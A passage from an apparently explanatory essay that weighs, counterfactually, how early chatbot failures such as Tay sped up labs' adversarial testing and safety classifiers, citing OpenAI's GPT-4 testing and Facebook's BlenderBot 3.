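The limits depend on the assumption that the separate cases would have happened on the same dates without the failures. The two-year figure could also be too low, because OpenAI's testing of an image generator is an imperfect substitute for attacking a chatbot, or too high, because Tay was only one of Facebook's reasons for attacking its own chatbots.

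Some practices might never have been adopted if they hadn't started early. A lab that wasn't already doing adversarial testing before ChatGPT might have found it hard to introduce during the race that followed, when even Google was accepting more risk. If so, the failures before 2022 mattered more than a two-year delay suggests, because they helped establish the tests while companies still had time for them.

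However, OpenAI brought in outside experts to test GPT-4 while that race was getting under way, and the policies on dangerous capabilities came even later. Competition shortened some reviews, but labs still added new ones. Without the failures, therefore, labs would more likely have introduced some tests later than not at all.

Getting a safeguard earlier can still matter to the people who use a chatbot in the meantime. In 2020, Facebook collected hostile conversations that later helped train BlenderBot 3's safety classifier. If it had collected them two years later, the company would have had to launch BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 with weaker protection or delay the launch.
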